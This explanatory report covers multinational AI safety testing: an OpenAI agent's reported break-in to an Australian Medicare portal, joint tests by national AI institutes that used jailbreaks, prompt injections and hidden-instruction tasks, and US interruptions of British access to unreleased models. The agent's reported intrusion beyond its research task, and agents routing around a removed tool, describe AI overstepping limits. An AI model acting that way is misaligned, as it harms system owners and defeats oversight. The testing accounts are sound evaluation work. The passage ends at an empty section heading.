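# Multinational institutions for AI safety testing and monitoring across borders

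## Why national testing leaves gaps, and what states can pool

Multinational institutions for AI safety let several states test advanced AI models together, monitor what the models do, or share the cost of that work. They focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of these models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but people use them nearly everywhere. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that examine the models, mostly belong to single governments. Each depends on its own state's laws, budget and company contacts, and a model that causes problems abroad can fall outside all three.

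### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools and web access. The American developer OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending, and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest chronology, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

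Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password, and read parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, from a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email only the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, the day a ministerial staffer texted to ask whether the agency had involved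 it.

The damage was slight. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a company spokesperson said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, as entirely normal. That description is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt in the later chronology.

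Australia's own AI testers learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had no record of the incident for up to 54 of those days, then took another 29 to send its email. The last nine days passed within the Australian government. Cooperation between states would have affected each delay differently.

Detection took the longest. Services Australia did not spot the intrusion itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. OpenAI started its review only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, so Australia was warned only because of an unrelated incident elsewhere. If governments had routinely exchanged technical details of the July attack, Australian staff might have searched their logs weeks earlier,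 though it is uncertain whether they would have recognised anything.

Shared testing would probably have helped less. It usually relies on pre-deployment access, which lets an outside tester examine a model before its public release. This agent was internal and was already working on the open web. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal deployment and training among ten gaps in British arrangements, and the Australian case is an example of that gap.

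A duty to notify would have been the most direct way to shorten the 29-day delay. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 72 hours of its own record of 12 August, the warning would have come by 15 August, 26 days sooner. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed in late November that, in practice, companies decide how, when and what to report. Where duties do exist, reporting thresholds and limited follow-up weaken them. Californian officials held that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Australian intrusion was minor, so it would have been even less likely to reach that threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

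Australia has so far acted nationally. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review, and in November the government accepted its 18 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one asks ministers to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another suggests legal protection for developers who disclose near misses. Neither creates a duty yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the proposals contain no reporting rule and no start date. Even under a strict Australian law, the government would learn only of incidents that affect Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review accordingly mention Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

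The nine days inside government are a more ordinary problem, which no treaty would fix. A permanent contact point in each country, known to every developer, would at least have kept the email out of a public tip line. According to the tabled messages, the security chief of Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Governments as well as companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet, so a shared channel needs rules on who may forward a report.

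### What a tester can learn, and from what access

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To measure a capability, such as finding software flaws, testers write tasks with checkable outcomes, give the model the tools it needs, run each task many times and count the successes. To test behaviour, they place the model in a situation where a rule blocks the easy route to its goal, as happened with the Medicare portal, and measure how often it gets around the rule. To test safeguards, they act as attackers and try to persuade or trick the model into giving help that it should refuse.

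How much these tests reveal depends on the tester's access. If a model declines to write an attack program, a tester who sees only prompts and answers through the public interface cannot tell whether the model is unable to write it or a safeguard stopped it. Testing a version with the safeguards off distinguishes the two. Access to the model's written reasoning can help show whether it suspected a test and behaved better as a result. Access to the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, allows a tester to retrain it and look for abilities it does not normally show. Even then, a poor score is only a lower limit on the model's ability, because better tools or more attempts may raise it.

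Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent breaks through a barrier in one run out of 100,000. If *p* is the rate per run, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1,000 runs the chance is about 1%, and a tester would need roughly 300,000 runs for a 95% chance. In a real case, OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching through billions of runs, and developers hold such logs. For failures of this kind, access to records of what models have done may be more useful than another round of tests.

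Institutes mostly rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Commons committee concluded that this does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of a model differ. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The table compares the British and American institutes with the newer Australian one.

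| Institute | Place in government and money | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom (founded 2023) | About £66 million a year in press reports; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | None. It is not a regulator, and developers cooperate voluntarily (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee) |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology; about $10 million a year in press reports | No regulatory powers of its own; its parent body is a standards agency |
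| AI Safety Institute, Australia (launched early 2026) | Part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | The government plans a separate regulator and legislation in 2027 (Bot Mutiny) |

The two annual budgets are press figures, not confirmed here by official accounts, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports the extra £120 million without stating a period, so that money cannot simply be added to the annual budget. Still, on these figures, the United States, OpenAI's home state (the state whose law governs the developer), spends less than a sixth as much on its institute as Britain does.

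These figures support sharing costs, since countries that build separate laboratories will repeat much of the same work on the same few models. Cost is not the only consideration, though. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, and the Commons committee hopes that Britain can sell AI testing abroad. A government that sees its testers as a strategic asset or an export industry will want to know what it gains by sharing them.

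### Six functions, and an early classification

States can pool several quite different things:

- Pooled funding means that states pay into one budget for staff, computing power or test material that each would otherwise buy alone.
- Monitoring is a standing watch on what models do in use, and includes the collection and exchange of incident reports.
- Forecasting produces regular joint estimates of what models will soon be able to do, with the uncertainty stated.
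- Joint testing takes place when several institutes test the same models by an agreed method and compare results.
- Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept test results or certificates produced in another country, which spares the developer a repeat of the test.
- Verification is the checking by evidence, not by trust, that a state or company does what it has promised.

The activities states can pool require very different amounts of trust. A state can contribute to a forecast while disclosing almost nothing. Mutual recognition requires it to rely on foreign laboratories, and verification may require it to let foreigners into its data centres.

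*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to sort such functions. Its eleven authors came from universities and from two developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper argues for international action because people can use AI products across borders, and accidents and misuse also cross them, so national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home. The Medicare incident later illustrated this point.

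Ho and colleagues sort eight functions into two groups. The first, research, development and diffusion, includes conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The second, rulemaking and enforcement, includes setting safety standards, helping to put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. They combine these functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance; its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would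 bring researchers together around shared computing power and models, somewhat as CERN does for particle physics.

This scheme places testing under both safety research, which includes the evaluation of dangerous characteristics, and compliance, where audits and evaluations lead to certificates or licences. The laboratory work may be identical in both cases, but they differ in whether the developer can refuse and what follows from a bad result. Much of the difficulty over joint testing comes from this dual use, because a company that gladly helps researchers may hesitate once the same test can delay a product.

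The paper also ranks ways of monitoring compliance by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate. Bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, go further and examine whether a country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Detecting and inspecting large data centres, partly modelled on nuclear safeguards, would be the most intrusive. The paper predicts that agreement will become harder with each step.

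Parts of the paper are now dated. In July 2023 it could name only two possible homes for multilateral safety research, a proposed British taskforce and a proposed American research institute. More significantly, the monitoring it lists concerns compliance with agreed standards. Its eight functions do not include a system for telling foreign governments about accidents, which is what Australia most obviously lacked and which needs no prior agreement on what a safe model is. The paper's warnings that a joint research project could struggle to get adequate access to models, and that firms may restrict access to protect proprietary information, have held up better.

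### Legal forms and ways of paying

Institutions with the same function can have very different legal forms. In an informal network, government agencies agree to work together without a treaty. They can start quickly and stop just as easily, and none can compel another agency or a company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes, is one such network. In a treaty organisation, member states accept obligations under international law, usually with a secretariat and a common budget. Its rules normally bind the states, so they apply to a developer only once its home state has put them into domestic law. A global convention on AI safety, on which the Commons committee is now taking evidence, would have the same limitation. A supranational regulator holds powers that its members have transferred to it and can deal with companies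 directly. The nearest example in AI is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission.

In the Medicare case, a network could have let an American institute call its Australian counterpart in August, provided that OpenAI had told the institute and American law allowed it to share the information. A treaty could have required the United States to notify Australia, but the United States would have needed a domestic law to make OpenAI disclose the facts. A supranational regulator could have required OpenAI to report directly, but only where its members' law applied to the company. This regulator would be the strongest of the three forms, but Australia would have difficulty getting one because it would require the most from the United States, the country that least needs it to compel OpenAI to report.

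Funding arrangements differ in a similar way. An assessed contribution is a payment a member owes under an agreed formula, often based on national income. If a group of states used assessed contributions to fund a body with the British institute's reported budget, a member with 5% of the group's combined income would pay £3.3 million a year. The body could then hire permanent staff and plan beyond the next budget, although a large member could still do great damage by withholding its share. Voluntary contributions are easier to start because nobody has to negotiate a formula. They also let donors choose which work to support and when to stop, which is awkward for a tester whose findings may embarrass a donor's companies. An informal network usually cannot levy assessed contributions. Its members pay for their own staff and computing power, and a country with a small institute brings little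 capacity to a joint test unless a richer partner lends it some.

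## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

National institutes have tested models together through the Network. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Official accounts often describe them as ten countries, although the European Commission is the EU's executive.

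The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes a forum for technical experts. Members planned to do research, test models, agree on how to interpret the tests, and involve countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each of these four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It did not create a treaty, a common budget or any power over developers, so an institute can join one exercise and skip the next. The United States helped lead the first joint test but is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

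China is not a member, although its firms are the other main source of frontier models. The statement does not explain its absence. Chinese membership looks unlikely at present, because one American aim in the Network is to counter "authoritarian influence," according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the American institute's parent agency. Members can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, but the Network gives them no way to compare results with Chinese testers.

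### The pilot: three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, just before the network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to learn how several laboratories could run the same test. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the passage, to show how often the model makes up an answer. MMMLU measures performance in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) conceded that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. The published account does not give the number of questions.

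On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams swapped code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to the limit on tokens (the words and parts of words that a model may write) and the parser (the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text). A correct solution is marked wrong if the limit cuts it off before its last line or the parser extracts the wrong number. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of the errors in its first run came from the test setup.

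On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts, and their scores differed by more than nine points. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining its instructions and got 82.7. Singapore and Britain gave basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the other two. None of the scores is wrong, because the American one is closer to the best a tester can get from the model and the other two are closer to what an ordinary user would see. Readers can compare them only if each institute publishes its settings with its score.

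Only the Americans ran MMMLU. The model did better in English than in any other language, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili. However, all the worked examples were in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that native speakers would make such tests fairer, and included them in the second exercise.

### Ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the multilingual exercise, which ran in the months before February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight large language models (LLMs), Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten participating countries, but the report itself lists nine,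 not including the United States.

The full set contained 699 prompts per language. Of these, 400 came from a benchmark on privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, and 48 came from a Japanese set on private and sensitive information. The other 251 were jailbreaks or prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its rules, for instance by telling it to forget earlier instructions. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, mostly by correcting machine translations. Testing in some languages used only part of the set, so the two models gave fewer than the 13,980 answers that the full set would have produced in all ten languages.

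Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and wrote the grading guide. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. The other institutes supplied translators and graders, which let a small institute such as Kenya's contribute without much computing power. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as joint leaders.

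A third model first graded every answer on whether it was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Human speakers of each language then graded the same answers, and the published results use their grades. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report names both models but calls them A and B in the results, so readers cannot tell which scored lower.

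The safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model. In Japan's own runs, prompt injections succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English for one model, and 33% and 23% for the other. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B.

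These gaps are hard to interpret because translation can change the test. One English prompt was a request to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. The Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, yet graders in Canada judged the answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright. A prompt about the poem, meant to tempt the model into violating copyright, therefore no longer involved anything illegal. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, but a mistranslated prompt may cause a real difference.

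### How the choice of grader changes a result

In one prompt from Japan's part of the exercise, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model being tested warned about legal and ethical problems but also explained what the test required. The grading model accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning. The human grader rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the act. The most common reason for disagreement across the exercise was that an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

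The table shows the effect on 400 Japanese answers from a single model.

| Verdict on 400 answers | Grading model | Human graders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acceptable, and a refusal | 67 | 152 |
| Acceptable, but not a refusal | 292 | 167 |
| Unacceptable | 41 | 81 |
| Share acceptable | 89.8% | 79.8% |

Humans agreed with the grading model's rejection of 41 of the first model's answers, and found another 40 unacceptable answers among the 292 non-refusals it had accepted. This reduced the number of acceptable answers from 359 to 319 and almost doubled the failure rate, from 10.3% to 20.3%. For the second model, the number of rejections rose from 11 to 30. The first model still failed more often, but the gap between the two grew from 7.5 to nearly 13 percentage points. An institute that relied on automated grading alone would have missed about half of the first model's failures and almost two-thirds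 of the second's.

A fixed correction would not solve the problem, because the error varied by language. Over all the tests, humans and the grading model disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In Kiswahili the grading model sometimes erred in the other direction and rejected answers that humans found harmless. The human verdicts also have weaknesses. The Japanese graders could see which model had written an answer and how the grading model had judged it, and one person graded all the Telugu answers, so a second human might also have changed the scores in these languages.

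### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise tested agents, whereas the earlier ones had tested conversation. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe its two strands in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the strand on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, calls the exercise the Network's largest test to date.

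In the first strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks once in each of nine languages, for a total of 2,808 runs. The languages were those of the second exercise, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay removed. The agents used simulated tools, so the runs could not harm anyone. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English runs, while France and South Korea also tried other models and settings.

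The tasks covered three kinds of danger. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent had to complete the request and ignore the instruction. In the rest, an innocent request was vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. The agent had to leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

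The larger model, whose weights are private, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller, open-weight model averaged about 23%. Even the best of these results was below the result for the weakest category in the multilingual exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap does not measure how much more dangerous agents are than chatbots, but it is large enough to be concerning.

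A failure did not always mean that the agent was dangerous, because agents also failed if they refused or botched an innocent task. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. On tasks that tested for information leaks, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's graders suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expected safety to decline as the models learned the language better.

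Two other models graded the agents' runs, and humans then checked every run. This time the organisers kept the models' verdicts off the main grading sheet. On average, one model disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. The grading problem was therefore worse with agents, because a grader must follow a whole series of actions and decide when a plan turned harmful.

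For the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, called E and F. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The models worked as agents and had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into practice systems. The test used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model made ten attempts per task, or 1,190 in a full round. The teams then varied the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the temperature (which controls how random a model's choices are) one at a time.

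The choice of benchmark affected success most. In the runs used to compare prompts, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of the Cybench ones, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, and removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. When the testers took away the Python tool but left Python installed, the agents often ran it through the command line instead.

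Faults in the test distorted some scores. One task referred to the file encrypt.py as encrypt.txt, and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the computing environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The agents could have worked around many of these faults, so the scores may have understated what a stronger model would achieve.

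Seah and colleagues mix up how temperature affected two of the models. Their detailed results show that Model E did worse at high temperatures and that temperature hardly affected Model F, but their closing findings reverse the two. The British summary repeats the error. The advice to tune the settings for each model holds either way, but anyone who compared the models using only the summary would be misled.

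The cybersecurity strand also gives reason to doubt the results on leaks and fraud, where each task was run only once. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did so with 45. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can do such a task. With 156 tasks run once each, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way from chance alone. Many of the differences between languages are no larger than that.

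### How long the exercises took

The pilot is the only exercise with a recorded start. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) links each exercise to one of the Network's meetings in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver.

| Exercise | Start | Publication | Time from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | October 2024 | 20 November 2024 | Three to seven weeks |
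| Languages | Not recorded | Australian web page 10 February 2025; evaluation report June 2025 | Unknown; about four months passed between the two publications |
| Agents | Not recorded | 17 July 2025 | Unknown; at most about five months if work began after 10 February |

The estimate for the third exercise is plausible for the strand on leaks and fraud, which used lessons from the multilingual test. It is less certain for cybersecurity, because Japan's section of the multilingual report mentions a cybersecurity evaluation running in parallel before February 2025. The versions of both reports that name Vij, Seah and their colleagues appeared in January 2026.

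The pilot was fast because three teams reused public benchmarks on one model. Translation and human grading probably caused much of the delay in the later exercises. If a company plans to release a model in a few weeks, an exercise like the second or third would come too late to affect the decision. It could still improve the methods each institute uses in its own pre-release tests.

The Network published three joint tests in its first eight months and apparently none in the following year. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which covers the Network's July 2026 meeting, does not mention a fourth test, though members may have run one without announcing it there.

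### From joint tests to written guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained that the new focus reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also argued that public trust in AI would help countries adopt the technology and create jobs. Britain became Network Coordinator, a role in which it helps shape the work and leads the drafting of guidance but gains no authority over the other members.

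The first result came in February 2026, when UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or normal performance, and choose the settings to match. They should check the transcripts for faults, report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to policymakers. They should also consider different languages and cultures. The pilot and the multilingual exercise had shown why several of these points matter.

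Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what to prioritise with limited money, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and surrounding software, rather than only the model. By July, Canada, France and Singapore had each published a paper on one of these questions. In its paper, Canada favours openness about methods but would withhold material on biological or cyber attacks that could help an attacker.

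The July meeting in Seoul coincided with the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is written for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model. It covers existing capability tests that software can grade, and explains how to set an objective, choose a benchmark, write code, run the test, keep logs and find faults.

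Much of the document's advice would have prevented problems in the joint tests. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, record the exact model version and settings, repeat each question several times, and check automated grades against a sample of human ones. They should also tune prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. As a starting point, the document suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. Without this split, an institute could tune its prompts to the test questions themselves, which would inflate the model's score.

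The document leaves out the following areas:

- how to design a new evaluation;
- how to interpret the results;
- tests of safeguards, including automated ones that count refusals;
- tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them as well;
- assessments that need experts in a field to judge the model's work;
- tests of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- studies of human uplift, which measure how much a model improves what a person can do;
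- open-world evaluations, a new field that tests models outside fixed benchmarks.

The Network's first formal guidance covers the type of test used in the pilot. It excludes the main subjects of the two larger exercises, which were safeguards in the multilingual exercise and agents in the third. It also offers no advice on testing in several languages, even though members had agreed in February that this was important. The lack of guidance on interpretation also matters for joint work, because two institutes could follow every step, obtain the same score and still disagree on whether the model is safe to release.

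The document also does not provide a way to check the institutes themselves. Chemical laboratories can take a proficiency test, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. In the Network's pilot, nobody knew the model's true score in advance, and the teams found the faulty settings only because their results disagreed. If all three had made the same mistake, they would not have found it by comparing results.

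### Did dropping "safety" weaken the Network?

Critics could take the change of name to mean that members gave up on preventing harm and settled for a technical service to industry, and there is some evidence for this. In the founding statement of 2024, members promised to help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. The British announcement of 2025 has much more about trust, adoption and jobs. According to NIST, the American institute takes part to promote innovation and American values as well as sound technical practice. The guidance that followed covers what models can do, but not how they behave or whether their safeguards work.

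The timing does not fit the charge very well. The Network published its last joint test in July 2025, five months before the name change, so the renaming cannot have started the pause. The two largest institutes had also already dropped "safety" from their names. The Network had treated its joint exercises as studies of method even under its old name. All three reports put lessons for testers ahead of findings about models, and two did not identify which model had produced which result.

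Members also have a good reason to concentrate on measurement. In the first run of the pilot, institutes could not agree on a score for school mathematics, and they need reliable measurements before they can credibly issue a joint warning about a dangerous model.

Their other stated reason, the pace of AI development, is harder to reconcile with the work so far. Agents are changing quickly and were the subject of the Network's largest exercise, yet its first guidance leaves them to other publications. According to the British institute's account of the Seoul meeting, agents will receive particular attention in the next round. If guidance on agents appears soon, along with new joint tests, the new name will have done little harm, but a longer delay would strengthen the critics' case.

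## British access to unreleased American models

Britain's AI Security Institute has voluntary agreements with developers that let it test American models before release. In 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt this access, once through a legal order and once, according to press reports, by asking.

### How the institute gained access

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, a document that records intentions and normally creates no enforceable duties. According to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, they agreed to develop tests together, look into exchanging staff, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. None of this required anything of developers, since anyone can test a public model.

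The institute therefore had to win over the companies itself. In May 2024, when it had just over 30 staff in London, it announced an office in San Francisco, close to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute released its first test results at the same time. The five models tested were already public, and all remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. By November the institute had moved on to unreleased models. The AI Security Institute lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart, published on 19 November 2024. This went further than the joint test of a public model planned in the memorandum.

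Ministers planned to give the institute a more secure status. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes an AI bill that would have made it an arm's-length government body. However, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still described the institute in November 2026 as dependent on developers' goodwill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle in an interview that he would consider regulation if it became a better way to maintain Britain's insight into frontier development. At the time of the interview, the institute had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

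Outsiders cannot easily check how much access these agreements provide. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

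The benefits became clearer in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The institute found it substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Within about a week, the UK government warned business leaders about this finding in an open letter, which also included the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. A government without its own testers would have had to rely on the developer's account.

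### The June directive

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed letter", a notice to a particular firm that a specific export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

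Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It argued that the bypass exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the procedure was quick. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a congressional committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

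A minister confirmed in the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had already tested both models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. One peer claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards, some of which might yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister did not dispute the findings and answered that existing regulators were best placed to handle risks in their own sectors. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a very broad range of requests. Both claims could be true, because a bypass that works on fewer requests can still produce dangerous instructions.

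*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) dates the end of the controls to 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

While the order was still in force, the White House asked another company, OpenAI, to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. An executive order earlier that month had promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government 30 days before wider release, and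 had ruled out a de facto licensing regime. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later reported that the government also had to approve the two companies' lists of partners for their most powerful models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

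British politicians had noticed the effect by early July. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade, said at a hearing that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan did not contest this, according to the transcript (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He replied that Britain should secure enough of the technology it cannot make, buy from several suppliers, and build some parts that other countries need. This may work for chips, his main example, but it is harder to apply to testing, because a tester who needs one company's model cannot substitute another's.

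### The withheld model and the October reversal

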